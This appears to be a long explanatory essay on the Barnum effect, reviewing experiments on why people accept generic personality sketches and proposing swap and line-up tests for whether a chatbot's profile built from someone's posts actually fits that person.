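Meehl also meant the name "Barnum effect" to cover reports in which safe statements surround riskier ones that may be wrong, though summaries of the effect often omit this part of his definition. In Ruth's profile, for example, the claim that she finishes what she starts, which her posts partly contradict, comes between a remark that would suit most people and a detail she supplied herself.

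Meehl used the term "Barnum effect" for a fault in reports, but psychologists now use it for readers' tendency to rate general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves in particular.

Students still show this tendency. Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, gave a short fake test online to 2,269 psychology undergraduates in five cohorts before their first course on psychological measurement. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* gives the average rating as 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, below the 4.31 that Forer's students gave his test. The 85% figure measures confidence in the test, which a student could have without thinking that every statement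 in the feedback was true.

### Belief that the profile is personal

Most later experiments followed Forer's procedure, in which students take a test, wait while someone supposedly scores it, receive identical sketches and rate them. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed several decades of this work in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* to find out what raises or lowers the ratings.

People tend to rate a general personality sketch as more accurate when they think it was written for them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave students the same sketch, but told some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as a more accurate description of their own personalities. Several later experiments found the same. Two others found no statistically significant difference, although their results were mostly in the same direction.

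Snyder then varied how personal a horoscope seemed, in an experiment that Danis (1980) describes in *L'effet Barnum*, a thesis from the University of Quebec. Three groups of students read the same passage from an astrology book. Snyder told one group that it was true of people in general, another that he had based it on the year and month of their birth, and the third that he had also used the day. Ratings rose with each added detail. This result is especially relevant to chatbots because the ratings depended on what students were told about the horoscope's basis, even though the text was the same.

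### Favourable content

Readers also tend to accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones. Danis had 44 psychology students take a fake fifty-question test. A week later, half received a favourable sketch and half an unfavourable one on the same eleven themes. Each student rated, on a nine-point scale, how well the statements fitted them and how well they fitted most people. The two ratings combined averaged 6.49 for the favourable sketch and 4.83 for the unfavourable one. The students may therefore have found the favourable statements truer of everyone, rather than just more pleasant to hear about themselves.

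An earlier experiment by Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger found that students accepted favourable and unfavourable sketches equally. The researchers measured acceptance by having judges rate the students' written comments, which may have been too crude a measure. Two later teams asked students to rate the same sketches themselves, and both found that students accepted the favourable sketch more readily.

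In Rutledge (1995), *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures*, a favourable rewrite of Forer's sketch did no better than the standard version. But only 35 students took part, and neither version was really unfavourable, so this does not contradict the other results.

It is harder to say why favourable sketches do better, but two studies suggest that people accept kind statements more often because they are more often true. Snyder and Shenkel asked a separate group of more than 140 students how true each statement was of people in general. These students rated the favourable sketch as truer, and once Snyder and Shenkel adjusted for this, they no longer found a significant effect of favourability. Weinberger and Bradley used a similar method and got an equivalent result.

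Danis points out that people asked to judge what is true of "people in general" may think of themselves. Their answers would then contain the same bias that the adjustment is supposed to remove, and the adjustment could hide a real preference for flattery. A better base rate would come from evidence that does not depend on self-description, such as ratings by acquaintances.

### The status of the source

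Most experiments have found that people believe a personality sketch about as readily from a student as from a psychologist. Snyder and Larson's students gave a general sketch an average of 4.6 whether it supposedly came from a clinical psychologist or a graduate student. Ulrich and colleagues had students test their friends and give them sketches, telling them only that they were studying personality. The friends' average was 4.05, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment when a psychologist delivered the sketch. The researchers treated these averages as much the same, although they came from separate experiments.

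One possible reason is that the participants did not see the sources as very different. Rosen checked this by comparing a psychologist with an astrologer. His students trusted the psychologist more but accepted both sketches equally. Rutledge's students had more confidence in a psychologist with a doctorate (7.2 out of 10) than in a clinician with a master's degree (5.5) or a computer (4.9), but the supposed source did not affect their ratings of the sketches. But his experiment had only about six students for each combination of source and sketch, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

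The source's status may matter more when a sketch is unfavourable. In 1976 Halperin and colleagues varied both status and favourability. Students accepted favourable sketches whoever had supposedly written them, but they accepted unfavourable ones less readily from a low-status source. Dickson and Kelly include this among their conclusions, although Dmitruk's team had found no such pattern using a cruder measure. Danis expected a computer's prestige to make unfavourable sketches more acceptable too. Students either answered questions at a terminal and received a printout, or answered on paper and received a handwritten report. The source made no difference to how they accepted either kind of sketch, but each group had only eleven students. We also can't infer much about how people react to a chatbot from how students reacted to a computer in 1980.

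The supposed method matters only slightly. In one of Snyder's experiments, sketches credited to a projective test, such as describing inkblots, averaged 4.54, those credited to an interview 4.36, and those credited to a standard questionnaire 4.22. Other experiments found the same order or no clear difference. When Collins and colleagues used a satirical test, the sketches it supposedly produced averaged 3.84, compared with 4.06 for a genuine test. Center for Inquiry (1991) reports that the effect also occurs with palmistry, handwriting analysis and Tarot cards.

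### Who accepts general profiles

The reader's confidence in the test predicts acceptance better than the status of the source does, but estimates of the correlation between confidence and acceptance vary widely. It was .12 in an experiment by Snyder and colleagues and .38 in Rutledge's. *Influencing Factors and Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in MBTI Personality Tests* reports that belief in personality tests explained 61% of the variation in how strongly 79 students endorsed vague descriptions, which corresponds to a correlation of about .78. These correlations do not show that confidence causes acceptance, since someone who gives generous ratings might score high on both.

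People with a strong need for approval tend to accept favourable sketches more and unfavourable ones less. Dickson and Kelly report correlations of about .3 in size from one such experiment. Several studies found higher acceptance among people who think outside forces control their lives, although one of Snyder's did not. Most comparisons of men and women found no difference.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether education affects how people respond to general sketches. Greene found that senior psychology students gave them lower ratings than less advanced students did. In Rutledge's small sample, marks and years at college together accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings, though he estimated that the figure would fall to about 23% in a new sample. Stagner found that college students, industrial supervisors and personnel managers accepted general sketches equally. Hunt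 and Biggs (2011), in *Gullibility and Psychometrics*, conclude that employees may be less ready to accept false descriptions than earlier research suggests.

A simpler reason some people give higher ratings is that the sketch fits them better. In *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, Poškus (2014) correlated the Big Five scores of 243 Lithuanian university students with their ratings of an entire profile, then repeated the analysis after adjusting for how accurate they had found each statement. Among students who received the same flattering profile, the correlation between conscientiousness and the overall rating fell from .46 to .10 after the adjustment.

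Poškus treats what remains after the adjustment as the Barnum effect proper and concludes that it too is linked to personality. That conclusion looks weak, because only five of his 140 adjusted correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about seven.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the Barnum effect, and more than one could be right. For each of the main explanations, the table gives a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

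| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The statements are true | Ratings depend on how well a statement fits the reader, wherever the reader thinks it came from |
| People prefer flattery | If two statements are true of equally many people, readers rate the kinder one higher |
| Vague wording lets readers supply examples | If two statements are true of equally many people, readers rate the vaguer one higher |
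| People overlook how many others a statement fits | Readers find a profile less revealing once they learn how many others it fits |

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit, not because they are gullible. The same people, they say, would object if told that they had one brown eye and one grey. Forer's results partly support this, since only 12 of his 39 students agreed that some of their hopes were unrealistic.

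Poškus's experiment provides better evidence. Two or three weeks after his students completed a 240-item questionnaire, he gave each of them a profile of five statements, one for each Big Five trait. He randomly assigned each student to receive their real results, a reversed version of them, a flattering profile, or a profile that described them as average on every trait. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating was 5 for the reversed profiles and 6 for each of the other three types.

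The students could therefore tell a wrong profile from a right one to some extent. Students with a real profile gave a higher rating than students with a reversed one in about 75% of pairings, counting ties as half. Ratings of single statements also followed the students' questionnaire scores. Everyone in the flattering group read the same sentence about conscientiousness, and the more conscientious students tended to rate it as more accurate, with a correlation of .57. The correlation was .53 for extraversion but only .20 for openness.

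But the truth of the statements can't fully explain the high ratings. Telling readers that a sketch is for them raises its rating without making it any truer. A median of 5 out of 7 is also high for a reversed profile, although many of the reversals were mild because they moved students near the average to one end of the scale. And even if every statement in a sketch is true, the test may not work. Forer's students had no good reason to give his test 4 out of 5, even if they could reasonably agree that they criticised themselves.

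Readers prefer favourable sketches, but the adjusted results suggest that this may be because favourable statements are more often true, which weakens the evidence for flattery. Some of the statements that Forer's students accepted most often were unflattering, including those about self-criticism, doubt and hidden insecurity. Fifteen of the students were uncertain about the remark on unused capacity, which is close to a compliment.

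One detail in Poškus's experiment does favour the flattery explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of people would score high on a desirable trait under the questionnaire's scoring rules, and about 42% would score average. The flattering profile therefore probably fitted fewer students than the average one, yet its ratings were no lower.

Readers might accept a vague statement because they interpret it in whatever way suits them. When Ruth reads that she notices more than she lets on, she may remember a meeting in which she spotted a colleague's mistake and kept quiet. The chatbot knew nothing about the meeting, but the memory makes its sentence seem perceptive. She is less likely to search for occasions when she noticed nothing. *Confirmatory Bias in the Evaluation of Personality Descriptions* (Davies, 2003) proposes that people accept such descriptions because they tend to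 look for evidence that fits.

Vagueness is difficult to separate from base rate. Greene and colleagues gave some students a highly general sketch and others a less general one, and the highly general sketch received higher ratings. But its statements were also true of more people, which could explain the result even if the students did not search for examples. A fair test would compare vague and specific statements with the same base rate, for example "You sometimes doubt your decisions" and "You have regretted buying something in the past year". Dickson and Kelly describe no such experiment.

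Forer favoured the explanation that people recognise common traits in themselves but fail to notice them in others, so they overlook how many others a statement fits. Several experiments found that students rate general sketches as truer of themselves than of other people. In Danis's experiment the gap was about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale, judging by her statistical analysis.

Part of that gap may be reasonable. Ruth knows her own doubts directly, but her colleagues rarely mention theirs. She might rate the statement higher for herself simply because she is less sure that it fits them.

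People who rate a general sketch as accurate may still recognize that it isn't specific to them. Greene asked students separately whether a general sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals, and they agreed much more with the first. In a later experiment by Harris and Greene, students found general sketches more accurate than their real test results but less individual. When Rutledge asked similar questions, however, students' ratings of accuracy and uniqueness had a correlation of .76. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may draw the distinction only when a question prompts them to. If so, the question "Is this accurate?" doesn't prompt them to consider whether the sketch also fits other people. Experiments in which people try to pick their own profile out of several test more directly whether they can tell what is specific to them.

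These results suggest that people accept ordinary Barnum statements in large part because the statements are true of them, and that they accept them more readily when they believe the profile was written specifically about them. It is still unclear how much flattery and vagueness each contribute.

Suggestion may also play a part, because a profile can change how people see themselves. Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles describing them as high or low in dominance and love of change. On a later questionnaire, those described as high in these traits rated themselves higher on them. Anyone who wants to check a chatbot's profile against a self-report should therefore complete the questionnaire before reading the profile.

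### What to expect from a chatbot's profile

Given these findings, Ruth should find her profile more accurate than an identical one that she believed was about people in general. In Snyder's horoscope experiment, adding the day of birth was enough to raise ratings, and Ruth supplied twenty of her own posts. Her posts affected the result, unlike the astrologer's supposed calculations, and she can see that the chatbot used them because the profile mentions the workshop and the buses.

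The correct details may make Ruth trust the rest of the profile. Once Forer's students agreed with a certain amount of the sketch, they accepted all of it and the test as well. Similarly, if a chatbot is right about Ruth's evenings in the workshop, she might conclude that it is also right that she finishes what she starts.

A chatbot can also write general statements for a narrower audience than an astrologer can. Dickson and Kelly list four kinds of statement that Barnum profiles use: vague ones, favourable ones, two-sided ones such as "cheerful but sometimes low", and ones typical of the reader's group. A typical statement for students might be that studying isn't always easy, and one for hospital pharmacists might be "You worry about small mistakes that others would never notice". A pharmacist may find this remarkably specific, but it probably fits most of her colleagues.

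The older experiments suggest that the chatbot's apparent expertise will make little difference to how Ruth rates her profile, because the profile is favourable. Halperin found that people accepted criticism less readily from a low-status source. If that holds for chatbots, apparent expertise should matter more for a roast. Ruth's own confidence in chatbots may predict her reaction better than their general reputation does.

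All of this is a prediction and could be wrong. Most of the experiments used students who took a test and then received a printed sketch that they could not question. Ruth knows exactly what she gave the chatbot and can ask which post supports each claim. She may also doubt that a machine can judge character at all, and experiments with AI sources need to measure that doubt. A real profile also contains specific claims that Forer's sketch lacked, and an obvious mistake about her life could make her distrust even the sentences that fit.

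To test the prediction, researchers could collect posts from several hundred people and then give everyone the same general profile. They would tell a random half that a chatbot had written it from their posts, and the rest that it described people in general. Because both groups would read the same words, any reliable difference in their ratings would come from what the researchers had told them. A third group could rate profiles that a chatbot had really written from their posts. If their ratings were no higher than those of people who wrongly believed the general profile was based on their posts, high ratings would not be evidence that the chatbot had learned anything from the posts.

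## Testing whether a profile fits one person or anyone

Ruth needs something to compare her profile with. Even if she rates it 4 out of 5, the chatbot may not have learned anything about her, since Forer's general sketch earned ratings just as high.

Psychologists met this problem when computers began to write reports on patients from their questionnaire answers. Researchers often asked clinicians who knew the patients how accurate the reports were. Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity In Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, quotes the psychologist James Butcher, who compared this to a policeman showing a witness only a photograph of the suspect, when police usually have to use a line-up.

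Style can affect ratings too. Moreland describes a 1974 study by Chase in which clinicians rated reports from three computer services. They rated one service's reports low and complained about the English, but those reports agreed best with separate ratings of the patients. Chase used only three sets of questionnaire answers, so the result may not hold generally. The possible effect of style still matters for chatbots, which write fluently even when they have little information about a person.

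### Rating a stranger's profile

In a swap design, each person rates their own profile and a swapped profile, written about somebody else, without knowing which is which. Suppose 100 people give their own profiles an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the swapped ones 4.0. Only the difference of 0.2 depends on whom the profile describes. The other 4.0 comes from things that affect both ratings, such as kind wording, statements that fit most people and generous raters. If 3 is neutral, people rate their own profiles 1.2 points above neutral, but they also rate the swapped ones 1.0 above it.

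Luck could also produce a small difference. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap for 100 people has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of 1/√100, or 0.1 points. An average gap of 0.2 points is therefore two standard errors from zero, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Even if the difference is real, it is slight, because about 42 of the 100 people would still rate the stranger's profile higher, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve.

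### Choosing from a line-up

In a line-up design, people pick their own profile from several. If 100 people each choose among three profiles by guessing, about 33 will be right, with a standard error of

√(100 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 4.7.

If 45 people choose correctly, that is about 2.5 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do as well only about 1% of the time.

But some of the 45 were probably guessing. If *p* is the share who chose correctly and *c* is the share expected from guessing, we can estimate the share who really recognised themselves as

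(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Here that is about 17%. The formula assumes that everyone else guessed at random.

Generous raters can't inflate the result of a line-up, because everyone has to choose one profile. But a correct choice doesn't show that the profile is good, since someone may pick the least bad of three poor descriptions.

### Questionnaires and horoscopes

In 1955 the psychologist Norman Sundberg compared real interpretations of a psychiatric questionnaire, the MMPI, with fake ones. Dickson and Kelly report that women tended to prefer a fake interpretation to their real one, while men did not. Two judges found that favourable statements outnumbered unfavourable ones by five to one in the interpretations people accepted most, but only by two to one in those they accepted least. A fake can therefore have an advantage just by being more pleasant.

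Greene and colleagues set an easier task in 1979. They gave students their real results from another questionnaire, the California Psychological Inventory, and an inverted version in which high scores became low. Senior and graduate students could reliably tell which was real. Second-year students could do so in one experiment but not in another, which the researchers suspected had too few students (17) to detect a small effect.

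The best-known line-up is a test of astrology that *Nature* published in 1985. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), an earlier report on the test, explains that astrologers wrote descriptions of volunteers from their birth data. The astrologers predicted that at least half of the volunteers would recognise their own description among three. Of 83 volunteers, 34% did, almost exactly the one third expected from guessing.

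Carlson also showed the same sets of three descriptions to 94 other people, whose own descriptions were not included. In this group, 45% picked the description that was correct for the volunteer who had received the same set. Carlson attributed this high figure to chance, since nobody in the group could have recognised themselves.

Carlson repeated the line-up with results from the California Psychological Inventory to test whether people could recognise an accurate description of themselves at all. Of 56 people, 45% chose correctly. This is the same percentage as in the invented example, but because there were fewer people, it is only 1.8 standard errors above chance, short of the 2.5 that Carlson had required in advance. Carlson concluded that the volunteers had failed to recognise their questionnaire results, so their failure to recognise their horoscopes proved nothing about astrology.

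The result may have failed because the sample was too small. Carlson had planned a group of 128, but many people dropped out. If 45% of 128 people had chosen correctly, the result would have been 2.7 standard errors above chance and would have passed.

*Science versus the stars* (Wyman and Vyse, 2008) describes a similar test, in which 52 students answered a Big Five questionnaire. Three weeks later, each student tried to tell the summary of their own answers from another student's. They also tried to pick their own horoscope from two generated by computer. Pocketmags' *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?* reports that 79% identified their questionnaire summary. They did no better than chance with the horoscopes. However, their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both the summaries and the horoscopes.

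The students also chose the best match from all four texts. According to *Psychology vs Astrology* (Neuroskeptic, 2012), 55% picked the summary of the questionnaire they had answered three weeks earlier, 10% picked the other student's summary and 35% picked one of the horoscopes.

Standing and Keays (1986) used a swap design in *Computer assessment of personality*. They had 64 people mark which of 66 traits they possessed. Three weeks later, the participants rated other participants' lists as accurate as their own, and did the same with computer-written profiles based on the lists.

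One possible reason is that the lists were alike. If 50 of the 66 traits were desirable and two people each claimed 40 of those 50, they would share at least 30. Each would then agree with at least three-quarters of the other's desirable traits.

### Computer-written reports on patients

In other experiments, the judge was a clinician who knew the person. Moreland and Onstad had seven psychologists and a psychiatrist rate 86 pairs of computer-written reports. One report in each pair was based on the patient's own MMPI scores and the other on a similar but different set. The clinicians did not know which was which. The table shows how often they called each section accurate.

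| Section | Patient's own scores | Similar scores | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the answers | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Relations with others | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 |

The two sections with the highest ratings had the smallest differences. The section on symptoms was much better than the one on stability at distinguishing the patient from someone similar, although the first column alone would suggest that the report was better on stability.

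Prince and Guastello (1990), in *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, obtained a much weaker result. Four psychiatrists rated real and bogus reports that a computer had written from an inkblot test for twelve of their outpatients. Prince and Guastello put the reports' power to discriminate for any one patient at 5%. About 60% of the statements described typical outpatients.

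### Why the results differ

How hard these tests are depends heavily on the alternative profile. An inverted profile is easy to reject because it is wrong wherever the real one is clearly right. A stranger's profile is harder to reject, especially if the stranger is similar to the reader. Neuroskeptic suggests that some of Wyman and Vyse's students failed to pick their own summary because the other student was much like them. Harris and Greene's experiment suggests that a fake made of Barnum statements is harder still, because it may contain nothing that the reader can reject.

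The profile's format may also matter. Carlson's volunteers had to read graphs of 18 scales, which Carlson lists as one possible reason for their poor performance. Small samples add noise, and Prince and Guastello had only twelve patients.

People should recognise a summary of their questionnaire answers more easily than a profile inferred from their posts, because the summary restates what they have said about themselves. To estimate how much harder posts would be, suppose a model's scores for five unrelated traits have a realistic spread and each correlate at .3 with people's questionnaire scores, about what GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts. If each person saw their own set of scores and someone else's, and picked the one closer to their questionnaire scores, they would choose correctly about 66% of the time.

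### Profiles written by language models

No one appears to have published a test that compares the profile a language model writes from a person's posts with strangers' profiles, either by swapping them or by putting them in a line-up. In the closest experiment, *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024), 23 pupils chose between two versions of a science paragraph four times. GPT-4 used these choices to write a profile of each pupil's learning preferences, along with an opposite profile. Fourteen pupils picked the true one.

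That is about one standard error above the 11.5 expected from guessing. But with so few pupils, at least 17 had to choose correctly for the result to be significant at the usual level, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise the profile.

Before choosing a profile, the pupils had compared a personalised text with a generic one. Of the 12 pupils whose personalised texts matched their true profiles, 9 picked the true profile, compared with 5 of the 11 whose texts matched the opposite profiles. The difference could be due to chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the texts may have influenced the choice. A line-up should therefore come before anything that might hint at the answer.

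The table compares this result with the earlier line-ups. The last column uses the correction for guessing.

| Line-up | People | Choices | Correct | Standard errors above chance | Estimated recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson, horoscopes | 83 | 3 | 34% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Carlson, questionnaire | 56 | 3 | 45% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Wyman and Vyse, questionnaire | 52 | 2 | 79% | 4.2 | 58% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, GPT-4 | 23 | 2 | 61% | 1.0 | 22% |

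Other studies of language models don't include a stranger's profile for comparison. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to evaluate inferences from their own chat histories. This is a good way to learn which inferences people mind, but a high rating would have the same problem as Ruth's. Yun and colleagues ran a blind comparison, but both charts described the participant. Most participants preferred the chart based on the questionnaire, yet 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

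Research on charity appeals suggests that the test should also include a general profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. The studies measured donations rather than perceived accuracy, but the same could happen with profiles. People might rate their own profile above a stranger's only because the stranger's contains glaring mistakes, and still rate a general profile just as highly as their own.

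A good test would also include a summary of each person's questionnaire results, as Carlson's did. If people recognised that summary but not the chatbot's profile, the researchers couldn't blame the failure on people being unable to recognise themselves in any description.

### When the person is wrong

Both designs have the person judge the profile, but Vazire's model implies that acquaintances judge some traits better. People are better judges of their own feelings that others can't see, such as anxiety, while acquaintances can be better judges of traits where pride distorts a person's view of themselves, such as intelligence. If Ruth rejects a chatbot's statement that she leaves things unfinished, the statement may still be true.

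Carlson raises a related possibility, that people recognise a correct description but choose another to avoid admitting to a trait. In either case, a line-up would underestimate the profile's accuracy. A line-up can also overestimate it. If Ruth wrongly believes that she finishes what she starts, she may pick her profile because it repeats that belief.

Someone other than the profile's subject can judge whether it fits. Ruth's colleagues, for example, could rate her profile and a stranger's without knowing which is hers, as the clinicians did with Moreland and Onstad's reports. Someone could also avoid personal judgement by trying to match chatbot profiles to questionnaire results or records of behaviour. In another part of Carlson's experiment, astrologers tried to match each birth chart to the right one of three questionnaire results. They succeeded in 34% of 116 attempts, about the rate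 expected from guessing, and the volunteers' knowledge of themselves could not have affected the result.

These checks can rescue a sentence that Ruth rejects, but they can't raise the lift of one that everybody accepts.

### A procedure for readers

Ruth could run a small version of these tests with four other people and a helper. She has already read her profile and would recognise its wording, so she needs one she hasn't seen. The five should barely know each other, or they could find their own profiles by elimination.

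1. **Remove identifying details.** The helper gives each person's posts to the same chatbot, with the same request and about the same amount of text, in separate conversations with memory turned off. The helper then deletes anything that gives the subject away, such as bicycles, buses or the cat. Carlson's astrologers likewise had to leave out birth signs and anything about age.
2. **Mix in the strangers' profiles.** Each of the five people picks their own profile from all five. Guessing would give one correct choice on average, and three or more only about 6% of the time. One correct choice by Ruth would prove little, since she has a 20% chance of guessing right.
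3. **Estimate each sentence's base rate.** The helper shuffles the sentences from all the profiles, and everyone marks which ones are true of themselves. Keeping each profile together could distort the answers. Carlson found that people who preferred a description tended to prefer nearly every section of it, and discarded those ratings. People also need a direct question about how common a statement is. In one study that Moreland describes, raters could label a statement as a base-rate one, but they chose "correct" or "incorrect" 91% of the time.
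4. **Ask which posts support each sentence.** Ruth should do this last, because a chatbot's reasons can be persuasive, as they were for one of Yun's participants. She should also check that the posts exist and that they support the sentence.

The table shows what Ruth might find if the new profile made the same claims as the old one. The counts are invented.

| Sentence without identifying details | Ruth accepts it | Others who accept it | Support in her posts |
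|---|---|---|---|
| You notice more than you let on | Yes | 4 of 4 | None |
| You plan carefully and finish what you start | Yes | 3 of 4 | Checking labels, but two unfinished frames count against it |
| You would rather spend an evening alone than at a party | Yes | 1 of 4 | Leaving one party at nine |
| Fairness matters more to you than convenience | Yes | 3 of 4 | Posts about buses, but no choice between the two |
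| You sometimes doubt whether you have made the right choices | Yes | 4 of 4 | None |

Ruth accepts every sentence in the profile, but only the one about evenings alone is both uncommon in the group and consistent with her posts. Four people are too few to estimate the base rate well, and leaving one party early is weak evidence. Ruth could ask a friend how often she leaves parties early.

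## How people judge profiles made by machines

Most experiments on the Barnum effect credited the personality sketch to a psychologist, a student or an astrologer. Readers might react differently to a sketch credited to a machine. They might doubt that a program can judge character, or they might suspect that it has found something in their posts that they can't see themselves. Researchers observed the second reaction well before chatbots could write profiles.

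### A profile from word counts

In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) showed people profiles of their personality and values drawn from their social media. *You Are What You Post*, a Good Times newspaper article for which two of the researchers gave interviews, describes the procedure. The team recruited 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area. A program sorted the words in each volunteer's tweets or Facebook posts into categories that earlier research had linked to the Big Five and to five basic values. It then compared the volunteer's scores with other people's, and the volunteer read a paragraph about their most distinctive traits.

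All but one of the 18 people agreed that the program had captured their personality well. Some of them rarely posted or used only professional accounts, and one was "a little shocked that it works so well".

The program Warshaw's volunteers used may not have worked well. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) calls it KnowMe, also the name of the IBM program whose scores barely correlated with employees' questionnaires in the test by Gou and colleagues. If the volunteers used that program or a closely related one, nearly all of them endorsed profiles that contained little information about them. None of them saw a stranger's profile for comparison, so we can't tell how many would have endorsed any well-written paragraph. The newspaper's journalist also tried the program, using an old account with posts from high school, and was impressed. That profile included the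 line "You are consistent; you enjoy familiar routines", which would suit many people.

The volunteers found the profiles "creepily accurate", in the researchers' words, and worried about who else might read them, especially employers who might reject them before an interview. Yet in each situation the researchers described, more than half chose to share their profiles. Thirteen of 14 would share in return for recommendations of local events, and 10 of 17 would do so in a mock job application. Just over half agreed to post the profile on their real accounts.

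Warshaw and colleagues call it a paradox that people shared profiles they would rather have kept private. One reason was that refusing could look suspicious. A volunteer said an employer would see it as "more of a red flag". People also expected companies to take the data whether or not they agreed, so refusing seemed pointless.

The volunteers could also edit their profiles, but Springer and colleagues report that they were reluctant to change much, even when they disagreed with a statement or thought it showed them in a bad light. One said of the profile, "that's who the system says I am". People may therefore leave in a statement that doesn't feel true to them because they assume that the program knows better. A company that counted unedited profiles as accurate would overestimate even how accurate the profiles seem to the people they describe.

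### A mood meter that moved at random

Springer and colleagues tested whether people would trust a program that had no information about them. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. Next to the text was a gauge, the E-meter, which a caption described as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge actually moved at random each time the person typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction.

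The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate.

Some of them may have been right about where the gauge ended up. If the gauge was equally likely to drift either way, and a person's three events were mostly good or mostly bad, the gauge would match their overall mood about half the time. A person who saw one such match had little reason to suspect luck.

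But people also explained away the mismatches. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another reported that the gauge rose after "father" and after "trust", and inferred that it was treating both as pleasant words. A gauge that moved at random would rise after both words about a quarter of the time.

Three people seemed to believe that the gauge could detect feelings they had not put into words. One of them thought the text alone deserved a neutral or slightly negative reading, but the gauge had given a lower one. This person added that the week had been emotionally difficult, and so took a reading that seemed wrong for the text as a correct measure of their feelings. Ruth could do the same with the sentence about her doubts. If she doesn't recognise them, she can decide that the chatbot has detected doubts she hides from herself, and then nothing she feels would count against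 the sentence.

This was a small pilot. The first four participants were contacts of the researchers, who adjusted the gauge after each one. Nobody used a working meter for comparison.

### Labels on a skin sensor

In the E-meter experiment, people judged a machine's output. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) tested whether such output could change how people judge themselves. They gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures electrodermal activity, which is how well the skin conducts electricity and rises with sweat. The system labelled the signal as a measure of being "alert and engaged" for one group and "stressed" for another. A third group saw it without a label.

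The labels significantly affected which emotions people thought they were feeling. Participants described how they had tested the system, but they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such trackers to measure their feelings objectively.

The belief was partly reasonable, since a sensor does pick up changes in the skin that people can't feel. But skin conductance rises with both excitement and anxiety, so the same signal fits either label, and people's interpretation came from the label.

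Posts, like sensor data, can be interpreted in more than one way. If Ruth posts about repeatedly checking medicine labels, a chatbot could call this careful or anxious. If descriptions based on posts affect people as those based on sensor data do, she might come to see herself as whichever one the chatbot chose.

### Fictitious predictions from AI and astrology

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 238 people recruited through Prolific. They gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test modelled on the Myers-Briggs, and played a game in which they invested 10,000 virtual dollars over ten rounds. They then read three predictions of how they would invest in future. One supposedly came from astrology, one from their personality test and one from an AI model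 that had analysed their behaviour.

All three were generic texts that the researchers had prepared in advance. Each opened with a few words suited to its source, such as the position of the Moon or the "digital echo of your actions", but the rest was much the same in all three. Half the participants, chosen at random, read three times that they were rational investors who had a good grasp of their emotions and would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

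Participants rated each prediction on four scales from 1 to 7. "Personalised" combines two statements, that the reader could identify with the prediction and that it described them very well. The table gives averages over all three sources, taken from *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis on the same 238 people.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
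|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

The favourable text scored highest for being personalised, although it contained no information about the reader. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the predictions convincing. This was true of the favourable group, but the unfavourable group's averages were all below 4, the neutral point.

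The thesis also gives the differences as percentages, such as a 42% increase in how personalised the prediction seemed. These percentages mean little because they depend on where the scale starts. Perceived validity rose by 36% on a scale from 1 to 7, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would give a rise of about 48%.

Favourability affected people's ratings more than the supposed source did. People rated the astrology predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, and the AI and personality predictions about equally. The gap between favourable and unfavourable predictions was similar for all three sources, so people were no more objective about unfavourable predictions from an AI than about those from astrology.

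The favourable text may have fitted more people, as with the older Barnum sketches, so the gap may not be due to flattery alone. If most participants had played the game calmly, "rational" would describe them better than "impulsive". Lee calls the predictions "demonstrably false", but the researchers only made sure that they were unfounded, so someone described as rational may well have been rational. To isolate flattery, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of how each person invests.

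### Belief in AI and belief in astrology

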